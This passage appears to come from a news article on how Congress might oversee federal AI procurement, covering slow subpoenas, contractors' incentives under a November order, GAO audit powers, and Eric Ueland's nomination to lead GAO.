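Subpoenas remain untested on these agreements and can be slow. A House committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021. Companies usually have less reason to resist, which is why Democrats see contractors as a way around an uncooperative executive branch, according to the Associated Press, but the November order gives those companies a reason to resist.

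GAO could compare several agencies' contracts without asking the suppliers for anything, and its staff can hold clearances for classified work. Its 2021 questions about face recognition, for example, uncovered searches that one agency had not known about. But Trump has nominated Eric Ueland to lead GAO for a 15-year term, according to Government Executive. Ueland is deputy director of OMB, which wrote the rules on buying AI and must now write the guidance on contractors' dealings with Congress. He has said he is not "a plant". If the Senate confirms him, he will lead GAO in any audit of the rules his former office wrote.
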